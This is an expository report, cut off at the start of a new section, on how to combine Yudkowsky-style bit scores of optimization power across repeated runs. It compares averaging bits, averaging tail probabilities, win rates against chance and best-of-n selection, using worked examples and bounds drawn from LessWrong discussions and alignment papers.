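# Combining the improbability of outcomes over repeated runs of an optimizer

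## Scoring one run in bits, and why one run is not enough

In writing about artificial intelligence and agency, "optimizer" often means any process that steers some part of the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Examples include chess programs, thermostats, natural selection and people who repair tractors. One way to measure how strongly a process optimizes is to estimate how likely a result at least as good would have been without it. The smaller that probability, the higher the score. These probabilities quickly become very small, so people usually take a logarithm and give the score in bits.

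The score describes one result, but most optimizers run many times and rarely do equally well each time, so anyone who wants a single figure for the optimizer has to combine the scores of its runs. One can average the bits, average the probabilities and then take the logarithm, pick a target in advance and count how often the optimizer hits it, or rank the optimizer's whole pattern of behaviour instead of scoring outcomes. These methods all seem reasonable, but they can rank the same two optimizers in opposite orders.

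In this report, a *run* is one operation of the optimizer from start to final outcome. For a chess program, a run is a whole game, not each position it examines while choosing a move.

### The measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, first sketched the bit score in *Optimization* in September 2008. He explained it more fully that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which is now on the online forum LessWrong. The score depends on an ordering of the possible outcomes, a baseline distribution over them, and the outcome that the run reached.

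The ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed, and it need not be anyone's preference. In the running example from Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a space probe rolls to the bottom of a crater, and the ordering is that lower is better. The ordering doesn't specify *how much* better one outcome is than another, so a high score need not mean a valuable result. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong post, gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

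The baseline distribution gives the probability of each outcome if no optimizer were acting. With a finite list of outcomes, Yudkowsky's simplest version counts them, which treats them as equally likely. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, allow any default distribution and suggest reading it as what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action.

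To score a run, add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the run reached. The sum is the tail probability, $q$. The bits of the run are minus its base-2 logarithm:

$$q(x) = \sum_{y \succeq x} P(y), \qquad \text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 q(x)$$

Altair gives an example with eight equally likely states ordered from worst to best. If the run ends in the best state, one state in eight is at least as good, so $q = 1/8$ and the run scores 3 bits. Each extra bit corresponds to halving $q$, so the second-best state, with $q = 2/8$, scores 2 bits. The third-best scores about 1.4, the fourth-best scores 1, and the worst scores 0 because every state is at least as good.

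Ties lower the score. Altair also ranks the eight possible results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads still score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because the three ways of getting two heads rank equally and, together with the all-heads result, make up half of the possibilities.

The ordering and the baseline limit how high the score can go. One reader, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. It can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star) to power its checks that the coin is gone. Chance alone can also produce a positive score. Half of all random draws land at or above the median state and so score at least one bit, which is why Altair calls one bit in some sense the default amount, while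 being unsure how to feel about that.

Most of the trouble in applying the measure comes from choosing the baseline. Altair's second example is a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. Its safe arrival is extremely improbable under a uniform distribution over all the space that contains the two planets. If the baseline includes only orbits that pass through the launch site and have the energy its fuel can supply, the arrival is much less improbable, and the score drops. *Selection vs Control* (2019) attributes the difficulty to controllers. When a process generates explicit candidates and selects one, the obvious comparison is a randomly chosen candidate, but a controller takes only one path through the world, so someone has to make up the alternatives. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact figures for most real problems, and treats the measure as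 a standard to approximate. Combining runs is hard even when everyone agrees on the baseline $q$, so it helps to treat $q$ as settled for now.

### Two meanings of "improbability"

Yudkowsky calls $q$ the "improbability", and the bits are the logarithm of its reciprocal. The name is awkward because a more improbable outcome then has a *smaller* improbability. Many readers would expect the word to mean $1/q$, the "million" in "one in a million", which grows as outcomes get rarer. The LessWrong wiki's definition, which *How to measure optimisation power* quotes, is closer to that meaning. It describes a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to equal or beat, and gives it 19.9 bits.

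The same post discusses what "a million random tries" means. Someone who draws from the baseline until something as good turns up needs $1/q$ draws on average, here a million, but still has about a 37% chance of having found nothing as good after that many.

For a single run, it makes no difference for most purposes whether "improbability" means $q$ or $1/q$, since the logarithm of $1/q$ is minus the logarithm of $q$. Over several runs, "average improbability" is ambiguous because averaging $q$ and averaging $1/q$ give different results. Suppose one run ends in the best of the eight states, with $q = 1/8$, and another in the fourth-best, with $q = 1/2$. The average of $q$ (the mean tail probability) is 5/16, or one in 3.2, which is about 1.7 bits. The average of $1/q$ (the mean reciprocal) is 5, which is about 2.3 bits.

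### Two puzzle solvers

Yudkowsky's definition scores a single outcome in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* remarks that someone who measures a plan's consequences repeatedly, and who has a utility function as well as an ordering, might be able to score the plan itself. But it doesn't explain what to do with a list of bit scores from one optimizer. A long comment under the post addresses this problem by comparing two machines.

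The commenter imagines a puzzle like a very simple Rubik's cube, with eight equally likely states. Six of them tie for worst, the seventh is better, and the eighth is best. One machine always leaves the puzzle in the best state, which scores $\log_2(8/1) = 3$ bits. If the machine runs twice, there are 64 joint outcomes and only one is as good as what it achieved, so the total is 6 bits. If this total measured the machine's strength, running it a second time would double its strength.

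Dividing by the number of runs repairs this: the machine gets 3 bits per run, however often it runs. (Time is a less promising divisor. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reopened Yudkowsky's post for discussion, Richard Kennaway asked whether the score should be a rate in bits per second instead of a number from a one-off problem. Kennaway saw the snag at once. The score would then be proportional to clock speed, and nobody can make a desk calculator intelligent by running it a billion times faster.)

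The other machine is harder to score. It leaves the puzzle sometimes in the second-best state and sometimes in the best, in unknown proportions. In three runs it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, which makes 7 in total and 7/3 on average. That average is its power only if the three runs were typical. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before taking the proportion, gives it a 2/5 chance of reaching the best state. But the commenter points out that the true chance might be 0.9999, in which case the machine is practically as good as the first machine and the three runs were a bad sample.

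That number is too extreme to be a good example, because a solver that good would get two second-best results in three runs only about three times in a hundred million. A solver that reaches the best state in 80% of its runs and the second-best in the rest averages 2.8 bits per run in the long term, but about one time in ten, only one of its three runs will reach the best state.

The commenter therefore separates two quantities. The *optimization pressure* exerted in a run is Yudkowsky's score for the outcome of that run. The *optimization power* of the optimizer, also known as expected bits, is the average of that score over the optimizer's own distribution of runs. A single run can be a very poor guide to this average. A person might exert a trillion bits on the universe in the life they actually lived, yet average a million bits if that life were rerun from birth many times with irrelevant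 details changed.

Scores can still be added across runs. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, whereas the machine had to optimize every game separately. A total over all its games is a fair measure of how much optimizing it did, but not of how strong it was. The commenter's intuitions follow the same distinction. It seems natural to credit a person with more optimization for playing more games within one lifetime, but strange to multiply their power by a hundred because someone simulated that same lifetime a hundred times.

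The total of 7 bits, $\log_2(512/4)$, also depends on an assumption the commenter doesn't discuss. It counts a joint outcome as at least as good as the actual record only if it is at least as good in each attempt separately, which is true of 4 of the 512 joint outcomes of three attempts. If the order of the good and bad results doesn't matter, one best result followed by two second-best results is just as good as the actual record, so it should count too. At least 7 joint outcomes then qualify, and the total falls to 6.2 bits or lower. Whether bits add up over repeated runs depends on what "at least as good" means for a whole series of runs, and an ordering of single outcomes doesn't determine that.

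### Luck and unreliable ability

A single run can mislead in either direction. A process that only draws from the baseline, with no optimization, will still reach a 40-bit outcome about once in a trillion draws ($2^{40}$ is roughly 1.1 trillion). Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes a spectrum of games from fair roulette, where nothing a player does matters, through blackjack, where skill helps slightly, to chess and Go. Someone who wins a bet on a single number at roulette scores about 5 bits without showing any ability. Strong chess players sometimes lose to weak ones, and a spectator who saw only that game would get the ranking wrong.

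What a score shows depends heavily on where a run begins and ends. An early complaint about the measure was that it doesn't include the number of trials. A program that draws a trillion random outcomes and returns the best will score around 40 bits nearly every time. By this measure, the program has real ability, though crude, because all the draws happen inside one run and the program can repeat the result. If a person instead runs a chance process a trillion times and shows only the best run, the outcome is the same, but it is due to luck, and the next run will almost certainly be unremarkable.

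The optimizer also has to stay the same from run to run. An exhaustive search given ten years will outscore the same search given ten minutes. In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant proposed scoring a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. That seems right, and repeated runs make sense only if they are all runs of the same system.

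Two invented processes make the problem of combining runs concrete:

- The **lucky selector** reaches an outcome with $q = 2^{-40}$ in 10% of its runs. In the other 90% it draws from the baseline and does no better than chance.
- The **steady controller** ends every run at an outcome with $q = 1/4$, never better and never worse.

The name "lucky selector" is slightly misleading. Unlike the roulette winner, a process that reaches a one-in-a-trillion outcome in a tenth of its runs has an ability, though an unreliable one. Luck affects only which runs it works in.

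One hit is enough to distinguish the lucky selector from a chance process. A hit has a probability of about 0.1 in a run of the selector and $2^{-40}$ in a run of pure chance, so seeing one shifts the odds toward the selector by a factor of about a hundred billion. Chance remains a plausible explanation only if someone searched through an enormous number of runs to find this one, or if the baseline was wrong, which is probably more likely in practice. But the same hit is nearly useless for estimating how often the process succeeds. Compared with the lucky selector, a process that hits every time makes the observation ten times more likely, and one that hits in 1% of runs makes it ten times less likely. Reasonable prior opinions can outweigh a factor of ten, so an observer who has seen one hit can still have very little idea whether the process is reliable.

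Misses are a bigger problem than hits, because nine in ten runs of the lucky selector are misses that look exactly like noise. An observer needs seven runs for a better-than-even chance of seeing at least one hit, and 29 for a 95% chance.

A single run of the steady controller is very weak evidence that something is steering, because chance does at least as well a quarter of the time ($q = 1/4$). Chance would do that well on every run in only about one in a million series of ten runs, so almost all the evidence comes from the repetition.

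Yudkowsky holds that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for an optimizer because they would be so surprising without one. A commenter on his post objects that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, and the objection applies to all of these inferences. A p-value is the probability, if only chance were at work, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and $q$ has the same form. Evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the exact outcome is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one. If every optimizer worth considering would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The baseline gives only the probability without an optimizer. The probability with one depends on the distribution of outcomes that the optimizer produces, which takes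 more than one run to estimate.

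## The case for averaging the bits

With enough runs to estimate the distribution of an optimizer's outcomes, the obvious way to get a single score is to average the bits. The commenter who compared the two puzzle machines called this average optimization power. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give it as a formula in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If an optimizer $a$ reaches outcome $x$ with probability $p_a(x)$, then

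$$\text{expected bits}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\text{bits}(x) = -\sum_x p_a(x)\log_2 q(x)$$

To estimate the sum from a record of runs, score each run and take the ordinary mean.

The steady controller scores 2 bits in every run, so its expected score is 2 bits. The lucky selector's is about 5.3 bits. It scores 40 bits in a tenth of its runs, which contributes 4 bits, and the runs in which it does no better than chance contribute the other 1.3. Averaging therefore puts the lucky selector well ahead, and it would still be ahead if it hit in only 1.5% of its runs. Anyone who cares mostly about reliability will dislike this result, so averaging needs a fairly good argument.

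### Why average the logarithms?

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take their model from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, and hoped to do for optimization something similar to what Shannon did for information. "Information" had been a vague word, and Shannon gave it a unit that means the same thing in every context. In his theory, an outcome of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the entropy of a source is the average of this quantity over its outcomes. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits, tails carries 3.3, and a toss carries 0.47 on average. Expected bits are likewise the average number of bits per run.

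The parallel isn't exact, because Shannon's entropy uses one distribution and expected bits use two. In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Gietelink Oldenziel matches expected bits with cross-entropy, which scores outcomes by one distribution and averages the scores over another. Cross-entropy is roughly the average length of a message when the sender uses a code designed for a different source.

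Averaging also assumes that equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of what it measures. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, argues that this holds for the S-value, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of a p-value. Going from 9 bits to 10 adds as much information against a hypothesis as going from 19 to 20. P-values don't have this property. Lowering a p-value from 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits, but lowering it by the same amount from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only about 0.05 bits.

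Since $q$ is a tail probability of the same form, the argument carries over to optimizers, at least if the score is meant to measure how hard an outcome is to reach by chance. It doesn't follow that ten extra bits are worth ten times as much to anyone as one extra bit.

### Mixtures of behaviours

Suppose a hidden coin toss before each run decides whether a device behaves like process A or process B. If A averages 6 bits and B averages 2, the device averages 4. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later listed this property, linearity in mixtures, among their six requirements for a measure of optimization, and proved that few measures other than rescaled expected utility satisfy all six.

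Any process with a finite list of outcomes is a mixture of processes that each reach the same outcome every time. For example, the puzzle solver with the 80% success rate is an 80/20 mixture of a machine that always reaches the best state and one that always reaches the second-best. So anyone who accepts linearity, and agrees that a machine that always reaches $x$ should score the bits of $x$, has to average the bits. Someone who prefers a different way of combining runs must reject one of these premises, probably linearity.

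Linearity is useful partly because it makes records easy to combine. If two laboratories each run the same optimizer a hundred times, the average over all two hundred runs is the mean of their two averages. If somebody later finds that a sensor was unplugged in a third of the runs, the overall score is still the weighted mean of the score for those runs and the score for the rest.

But a linear average also doesn't penalize unreliability in itself. A process that scores 4 bits every time has the same average as one that scores 8 bits half the time and 0 otherwise. This seems harmless if the score is meant to measure how much optimizing a process does on average, but much less so if it is used to decide which process to rely on.

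Altair arrives at an average in a different way, working with deterministic systems. A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that these systems have a single trajectory and no sense of how often something happens. Variation between runs must then come from the starting state. Altair suggests putting a probability distribution over the starting states that one can't distinguish, then taking the expected value of the resulting distribution of optimization.

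One of Altair's proposed experiments perturbs a "glider gun" in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The gun keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. The experimenter would flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell. Altair expects most flips to either leave the number of gliders unchanged or reduce it to almost zero. Few runs would then have a count near the average. Perhaps for this reason, Altair mentions other moments of the distribution as well as the expected value.

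### What chance scores

A process that does nothing except draw from the baseline still gets a positive average. Suppose the outcomes are continuous and have no ties. The process lands in the best 10% of outcomes 10% of the time, in the best 1% of outcomes 1% of the time, and so on, so $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1. It follows that the probability of scoring more than $s$ bits is $2^{-s}$. The average of a quantity that can't be negative is the integral of these probabilities:

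$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-s}\,ds = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}$$

The median is only 1 bit, Altair's "default" amount. The mean is higher because a few very lucky runs raise it. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, give the same mean for S-values when the hypothesis under test is true. They express it as 1 nat, the unit for natural rather than base-2 logarithms, and describe it as the expected "noise" in the score.

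Chance alone produces fewer bits on average when there are fewer possible outcomes. The average is 1.09 bits over eight equally likely states and 0.72 over three. Greenland and Rafi note a similar effect for p-values from discrete data, which tend to be too large and so understate the evidence.

So zero on this scale doesn't mean "no better than chance". In *Draft*, Altair says it would feel more natural for the average state to score zero and the worst state to score below zero. The simplest fix is to subtract the score expected by chance. According to Greenland and Rafi, the statistician I. J. Good did something equivalent in the 1950s by subtracting 1 nat from each score. Greenland and Rafi decided against it because small scores then become negative, which is awkward for an amount of evidence. It seems less awkward for optimizers, since a run that ends worse than a typical random draw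 arguably *should* get a negative score. After the subtraction, the steady controller has 0.56 bits and the lucky selector has 3.86. The ranking can't change, because both lose the same amount.

Luck affects the average less as the number of runs grows, but the effect shrinks slowly. A chance process scores at least 2 bits in a quarter of its runs. Its average over ten runs is at least 2 bits about 12% of the time, and its average over a hundred runs is that high in only about one series in 4,000. A 40-bit fluke adds 4 bits to the average of ten runs but only 0.4 bits to the average of a hundred.

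Random outcomes would match the steady controller's ten-run average about 12% of the time, but they would almost never be as good as the controller's on every one of the ten runs. Averaging discards the evidence provided by the consistency of the results. This matters if someone wants to use the average to test whether an optimizer is present, but less if they already know one is there and want to measure its strength.

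### A cap on the average

How far above 1.44 bits a process can get depends on how much its behaviour differs from the baseline. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability with the optimizer to its probability without, averaged over the optimizer's runs. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical.

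Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses KL to bound how much the training of a language model can improve its average reward. The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that for any suitable function $h$ of the outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}_a[h] \le \text{KL} + \ln \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{h}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over the optimizer's runs and $\mathbb{E}_0$ the average over the baseline. The same formula gives a cap on expected bits:

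1. Let $h = -\lambda \ln q$, where $\lambda$ is any number between 0 and 1. Then $e^h = q^{-\lambda}$.
2. Under the baseline $q$ is uniform, so the average of $q^{-\lambda}$ is $\int_0^1 q^{-\lambda}\,dq = 1/(1-\lambda)$.
3. Put this into the inequality and divide by $\lambda$.

The result, in nats, is

$$\mathbb{E}_a[-\ln q] \le \frac{\text{KL} - \ln(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so the cap is the lowest of them. When KL is zero, the bound falls toward 1 nat (1.44 bits), the expected score under chance, as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The cap also holds for discrete outcomes, because $q$ then tends to be larger, which can only lower the average in step 2. Choosing the best $\lambda$ shows that, for any $m$ above 1, a process can have an expected score of $m$ nats only if its KL is at least $m - 1 - \ln m$.

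To apply this to the lucky selector, suppose there are $2^{40}$ equally likely outcomes and a hit means reaching the best one. The selector's KL is then about 3.5 bits, and its average is 5.3 bits, below the cap of 7.3.

A best-of-$n$ selector, which draws $n$ outcomes from the baseline and keeps the best, comes somewhat nearer to its limit. Mroueh converts the draws into exponential random variables and takes the largest, which gives a KL of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats when outcomes are continuous. The same conversion gives an expected score of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ nats. With 100 draws, the selector averages 7.5 bits against a limit of 9.4.

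The cap rises with KL faster than many similar bounds do. Mroueh shows that when very high rewards are about as rare under the baseline as in a bell curve, the average reward can improve only in proportion to the square root of KL. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses the same formula to prove a more general bound that doesn't require such thin tails. The bits of a run have a fatter, exponential tail, for which Mroueh's results give a slightly looser cap of $1 + \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}} + \text{KL}$ nats. Close to chance, the square root dominates, so a small change in behaviour can produce a relatively large gain. Further from chance, the cap grows roughly in line with KL.

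The cap gives some protection against absurd scores, since a process can't average many bits unless its KL from the baseline is large. But a rare event can raise KL too. Suppose a process draws at random in 999 runs out of 1,000 and reaches an outcome with $q = 2^{-1000}$ in the other. Almost anyone who watched it briefly would take it for noise, yet its KL is about 1 bit and its expected score is about 2.4 bits, higher than the steady controller's. (If KL is infinite, expected bits can be infinite as well.) A large KL also doesn't guarantee a good score, since a process that always reaches the worst of a trillion outcomes is very far from the baseline and scores zero.

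### Conflicts with utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel themselves constructed an example that is awkward for expected bits. Three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely under the baseline. One process always reaches the middle outcome. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores 0.585 bits. Another process flips a fair coin between the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, and the best, which scores 1.585, so it averages 0.792 bits. The second process has more expected bits than the first, but its expected utility is lower, at 2 compared with 3.

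The scores are even more misleading when compared with chance. Drawing at random from these three outcomes gives 0.72 bits and an expected utility of 2.33. The reliable process therefore scores below chance even though it produces more utility, and the coin flipper scores above chance even though it produces less.

Utility-based alternatives also have problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* appeals to the intuition that second-best out of three should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best. One version therefore replaces the share of baseline probability at or above an outcome with the share of baseline expected utility, measuring utility from the worst outcome up. This makes things worse in the three-outcome case. The two better outcomes account for all the utility above the worst, so the reliable process scores 0 bits and the coin flipper scores 0.40. Another version,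 due to John Wentworth, turns the utility function into a probability distribution and measures cross-entropy against it. It ranks the two processes correctly, but the difference between them in "bits" is the difference in expected utility. Doubling every utility doubles that difference, so a bit no longer has a fixed size.

A critic of purely ordinal measures raises a different problem. Agent A1 reaches the best state half the time and the third-best state half the time. Agent A2 reaches the second-best state in 99% of runs and the fourth-best in 1%. The critic argues that an ordering alone can't settle which agent optimizes more. Expected bits do settle it, but the answer depends on the baseline:

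| Baseline | $q$ of the four best states | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally likely states | 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 2.21 bits | 1.99 bits |
| Four unequally likely states | 0.20, 0.21, 0.90, 1 | 1.24 bits | 2.23 bits |

The agents' behaviour and the ordering of the four states are the same in every row. The critic concludes that averaging turns optimization into a kind of reward maximization, with $-\log_2 q$ as the reward, and that this casts doubt on the usefulness of a purely ordinal notion of optimization.

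Defenders can answer the three-outcome case fairly easily. As Altair stresses in *Draft*, the ordering is not a utility function, so it contains no distances between outcomes for the score to reflect. If the utilities are changed from 0, 3 and 4 to 0, 1 and 100, the ordering stays the same, but the coin flipper now also has the higher expected utility, 50 against 1. No score that depends only on the ordering and the baseline could agree with expected utility in both cases. Gietelink Oldenziel conceded under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that, from this point of view, the supposed deficiency of Yudkowsky's definition may not be so big.

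The reversal between A1 and A2 also looks reasonable if the score measures difficulty. Under the second baseline, a random outcome is at least as good as the third-best state 90% of the time, and A1 ends half its runs in that state. The best and second-best states are about equally hard to reach, and A2 reaches the second-best in nearly every run, so A2 is doing the harder task.

But the defence doesn't get rid of distances altogether. Altair's example, also in the comments, has five states ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One option gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. Altair says that choosing between them requires a numerical measure of how much better one state is than another, which is why agents need utility functions. Yet expected bits compare the options without one. If the five states are equally likely under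 the baseline, the first option averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. Averaging still puts distances between the states, but it takes them from the baseline probabilities.

One could instead average $q$, $1/q$, or the square root of either. Each fits the ordering of the states equally well but gives different gaps between them. The arguments from Shannon and from equal steps favour the logarithm, but they concern information and evidence, and someone comparing two optimizers may care about something else.

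In particular, they may care about failure. The bit scale has no upper limit in general, but its minimum is zero, so even the worst possible outcome is only 1.44 bits below the average for chance. A process that ends half its runs at an outcome with $q = 1/1024$ and the other half in the worst possible state averages 5 bits, well above the steady controller's average. Anyone who thinks that so many disasters should lower the score further has a reason to average $q$ before taking the logarithm.

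## The case for taking the logarithm after averaging

The process that ends half its runs at $q = 1/1024$ and the other half in disaster looks quite different when $q$ is averaged first and the logarithm comes last:

$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}_a[q] = -\log_2 \sum_x p_a(x)\,q(x)$$

The process has a mean tail probability of just over 1/2, so it scores 1.00 bits. Drawing at random from a continuous baseline gives a mean of 1/2 and a score of 1 bit, so by this measure the process is no better than chance, although it averages 5 bits per run.

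Taking the logarithm after averaging reverses the ranking of the two invented processes. The steady controller still scores 2 bits, because its $q$ is 1/4 in every run. The lucky selector's $q$ averages 1/2 in nine runs out of ten and is almost zero in the tenth, so its mean is 0.45 and its score is 1.15 bits. In the three-outcome example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where expected bits and expected utility disagreed, the reliable process and the coin flipper tie at 0.585 bits.

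Because the logarithm comes last, it can't change any ranking based on the mean of $q$. It only converts that mean into familiar units, so the case for this score is the case for averaging $q$. The converted score is not linear in mixtures. A device that ends half its runs at $q = 1/4$ and half at $q = 1/64$ scores 2.9 bits, although the two outcomes' separate scores average 4 bits. But the mean of $q$ is linear, so anyone who keeps it for each set of runs can pool the sets as easily as before.

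### A contest against chance

The main attraction of the mean tail probability is that it is the probability of something. Let $X$ be the outcome of a fresh run of the optimizer and $Y$ an independent draw from the baseline. Averaging over $X$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_a[q(X)] = \sum_x p_a(x)\,P(Y \succeq x) = P(Y \succeq X)$$

The mean of $q$ is therefore the chance that the optimizer fails to beat one random opponent, counting ties as failures. The steady controller fails in 25% of these contests and the lucky selector in 45%.

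In *A universal score for optimizers*, the forum user levin (2018) came close to this score while looking for a metric that would let people say AlphaZero is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. The "C-score" is minus the logarithm of the share of available actions that are at least as good as the one the agent took. levin suggests it can be read as a competition against a bot that picks actions at random, in which the agent's probability of losing is that share. The C-score covers one observed action in a deterministic setting. If the agent's results vary from run to run, its overall chance of losing is the average of its chances in each run, so keeping levin's reading requires averaging before taking the logarithm.

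Researchers who train language models use nearly the same quantity under the name "win rate". Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, draw one response from the trained model and one from the original model, and check which is better. They prefer this to average reward because people's choices between pairs of responses give only an ordering. Many reward functions fit the same choices, and which model has the higher average can depend on the function used, but the win rate is the same for all of them. Without ties, the win rate equals one minus the mean of $q$, with the original model as the baseline.

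The Mann–Whitney statistic, introduced in the 1940s, is a standard way to estimate this chance. To compute it, pair every observation in one group with every observation in the other and count the first group's wins, with a tie as half a win. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the estimated chance of winning. In a textbook example, six tortoises race six hares. One tortoise finishes first, followed by five hares, the other five tortoises and the last hare, so the tortoises win 11 of the 36 pairings. If the hares are runs of an optimizer and the tortoises are draws from the baseline, the mean tail probability is about 0.31 and the score is 1.7 bits. The calculation requires only the finishing order, not the value of $q$ for any single run.

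Splitting ties evenly also gives a random process the same score over every baseline. When ties go to the opponent, a random process scores 1 bit over a continuous baseline but only 0.83 bits over eight equally likely states. When each tie counts as half a loss, the process loses exactly half its contests by symmetry, so it always scores 1 bit.

For an unreliable process, running the contest is much easier than estimating expected bits. A hundred runs of the lucky selector and a hundred draws from the baseline would give a fairly good estimate of its 45% failure rate. Estimating its expected bits also requires knowing that a hit has $q = 2^{-40}$, and it would take about a trillion baseline draws to see one result as good. The advantage disappears for strong and dependable optimizers, which almost never lose. As levin points out, random policies are so unlikely to do as well as a good chess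 program that naive sampling is hopeless. One of levin's suggestions is to sample mostly from good policies and correct for the bias, but that requires an optimizer better than the one under test.

A contest also doesn't measure margins. In a comment on levin's post, AlexMennen compares two agents that each have three actions. One could get utilities of 0, 0.9 or 1 and picks 0.9, while the other could get 0, 0.1 or 1 and picks 0.1. They have the same C-score, though the first intuitively seems more successful. levin replied that only the order of the utilities matters in a deterministic game. AlexMennen answered that preferring 0.9 to 1 takes only a small error in estimating consequences, while preferring 0.1 to 1 takes a large one. AlexMennen seems right about the agents' judgment, but repeated runs would partly reveal the difference, because an agent that makes errors that large should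 sometimes pick the worst action too and so lose more contests.

The choice of opponent matters as much as any choice of baseline. AlexMennen notes that merging several similar actions into one changes the C-score, because a bot that chooses uniformly will then pick that kind of action less often. Vanessa Kosoy suggests using random programs in place of random actions, which would also change the odds.

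### The best of n random draws

A 2012 LessWrong comment compares an optimizer to a random search that generates $N$ options and chooses the best. The option chosen determines how likely each value of $N$ is. $N$ doesn't have to be a whole number.

For this kind of process, a best-of-$n$ selector, both ways of averaging have exact answers when outcomes are continuous. The tail probability of each draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the selector keeps the draw with the smallest. Its $q$ exceeds some value $u$ only if all $n$ draws exceed $u$, which has probability $(1-u)^n$. Statisticians call this distribution Beta(1, $n$). Its mean is

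$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \int_0^1 (1-u)^n\,du = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The contest gives the same answer with less algebra. The selector's $n$ draws and its opponent's one draw all come from the baseline, so each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best. The opponent therefore wins one time in $n+1$, and the selector wins the rest, which matches the win rate of $n/(n+1)$ that Gui and colleagues derive.

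The score is therefore $\log_2(n+1)$. The expected number of bits is still $H_n/\ln 2$, where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ is the $n$th harmonic number.

| Draws, $n$ | Mean tail probability | Minus its logarithm | Expected bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 3.46 | 4.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 6.66 | 7.48 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 9.97 | 10.80 | 0.83 |

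For large $n$, $H_n$ is close to $\ln n + 0.577$, so the difference between the two scores tends to $0.577/\ln 2$, or 0.83 bits. Much of that difference is already present at $n = 1$, where the selector picks at random. The scores stay close because a best-of-$n$ selector is reliable. With 1,000 draws, it misses the top 1% of outcomes only about once in 23,000 runs.

Any score of this type can also be read as a number of draws, since a process that scores $b$ bits loses as often as a selector with $2^b - 1$ draws. The steady controller is equivalent to the best of 3 draws, and the lucky selector to the best of 1.2. The commenter's method gives nearly the same result when there are several runs. If all their tail probabilities are small, the best-fitting $N$ is roughly one divided by the mean of $q$.

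Gui and colleagues give another reason to connect this score with best-of-$n$. They looked for the behaviour with the highest win rate at a given KL from the baseline. That behaviour multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by $e^{cQ}$, where $Q$ is the baseline chance of doing no better and $c$ sets the strength. (The 2012 comment proposes the same weighting as an alternative to best-of-$N$ and notes that the two agree when $N$ is large.) The win rate of best-of-$n$ is less than one percentage point below this maximum at $n = 2$, and the gap shrinks as $n$ grows.

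Best-of-$n$ isn't nearly so close to the limit for expected bits. A selector with 1,000 draws has a KL of about 8.5 bits and averages 10.8 bits. A process that multiplies baseline probabilities by a suitable power of $1/q$ can average 13.2 bits with the same KL, which is the maximum. But this process loses to a random opponent in about one contest out of ten, whereas the selector loses in one out of 1,001. By the mean tail probability, the process scores only 3.3 bits and the selector scores 10. Maximizing expected bits for a given KL therefore favors a process that loses more often but sometimes reaches extremely improbable outcomes, while maximizing the number of contests won favors a process very similar to best-of-$n$.

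All these formulas hold only when outcomes rarely tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with only two possible outputs, where the usual formula for KL grows without limit as $n$ increases, but the true KL never exceeds 1 bit. Ties limit the score in the same way. If the two outputs are equally likely under the baseline, the better one has $q = 1/2$, so the selector cannot score above 1 bit however many draws it makes.

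### Hitting a target fixed in advance

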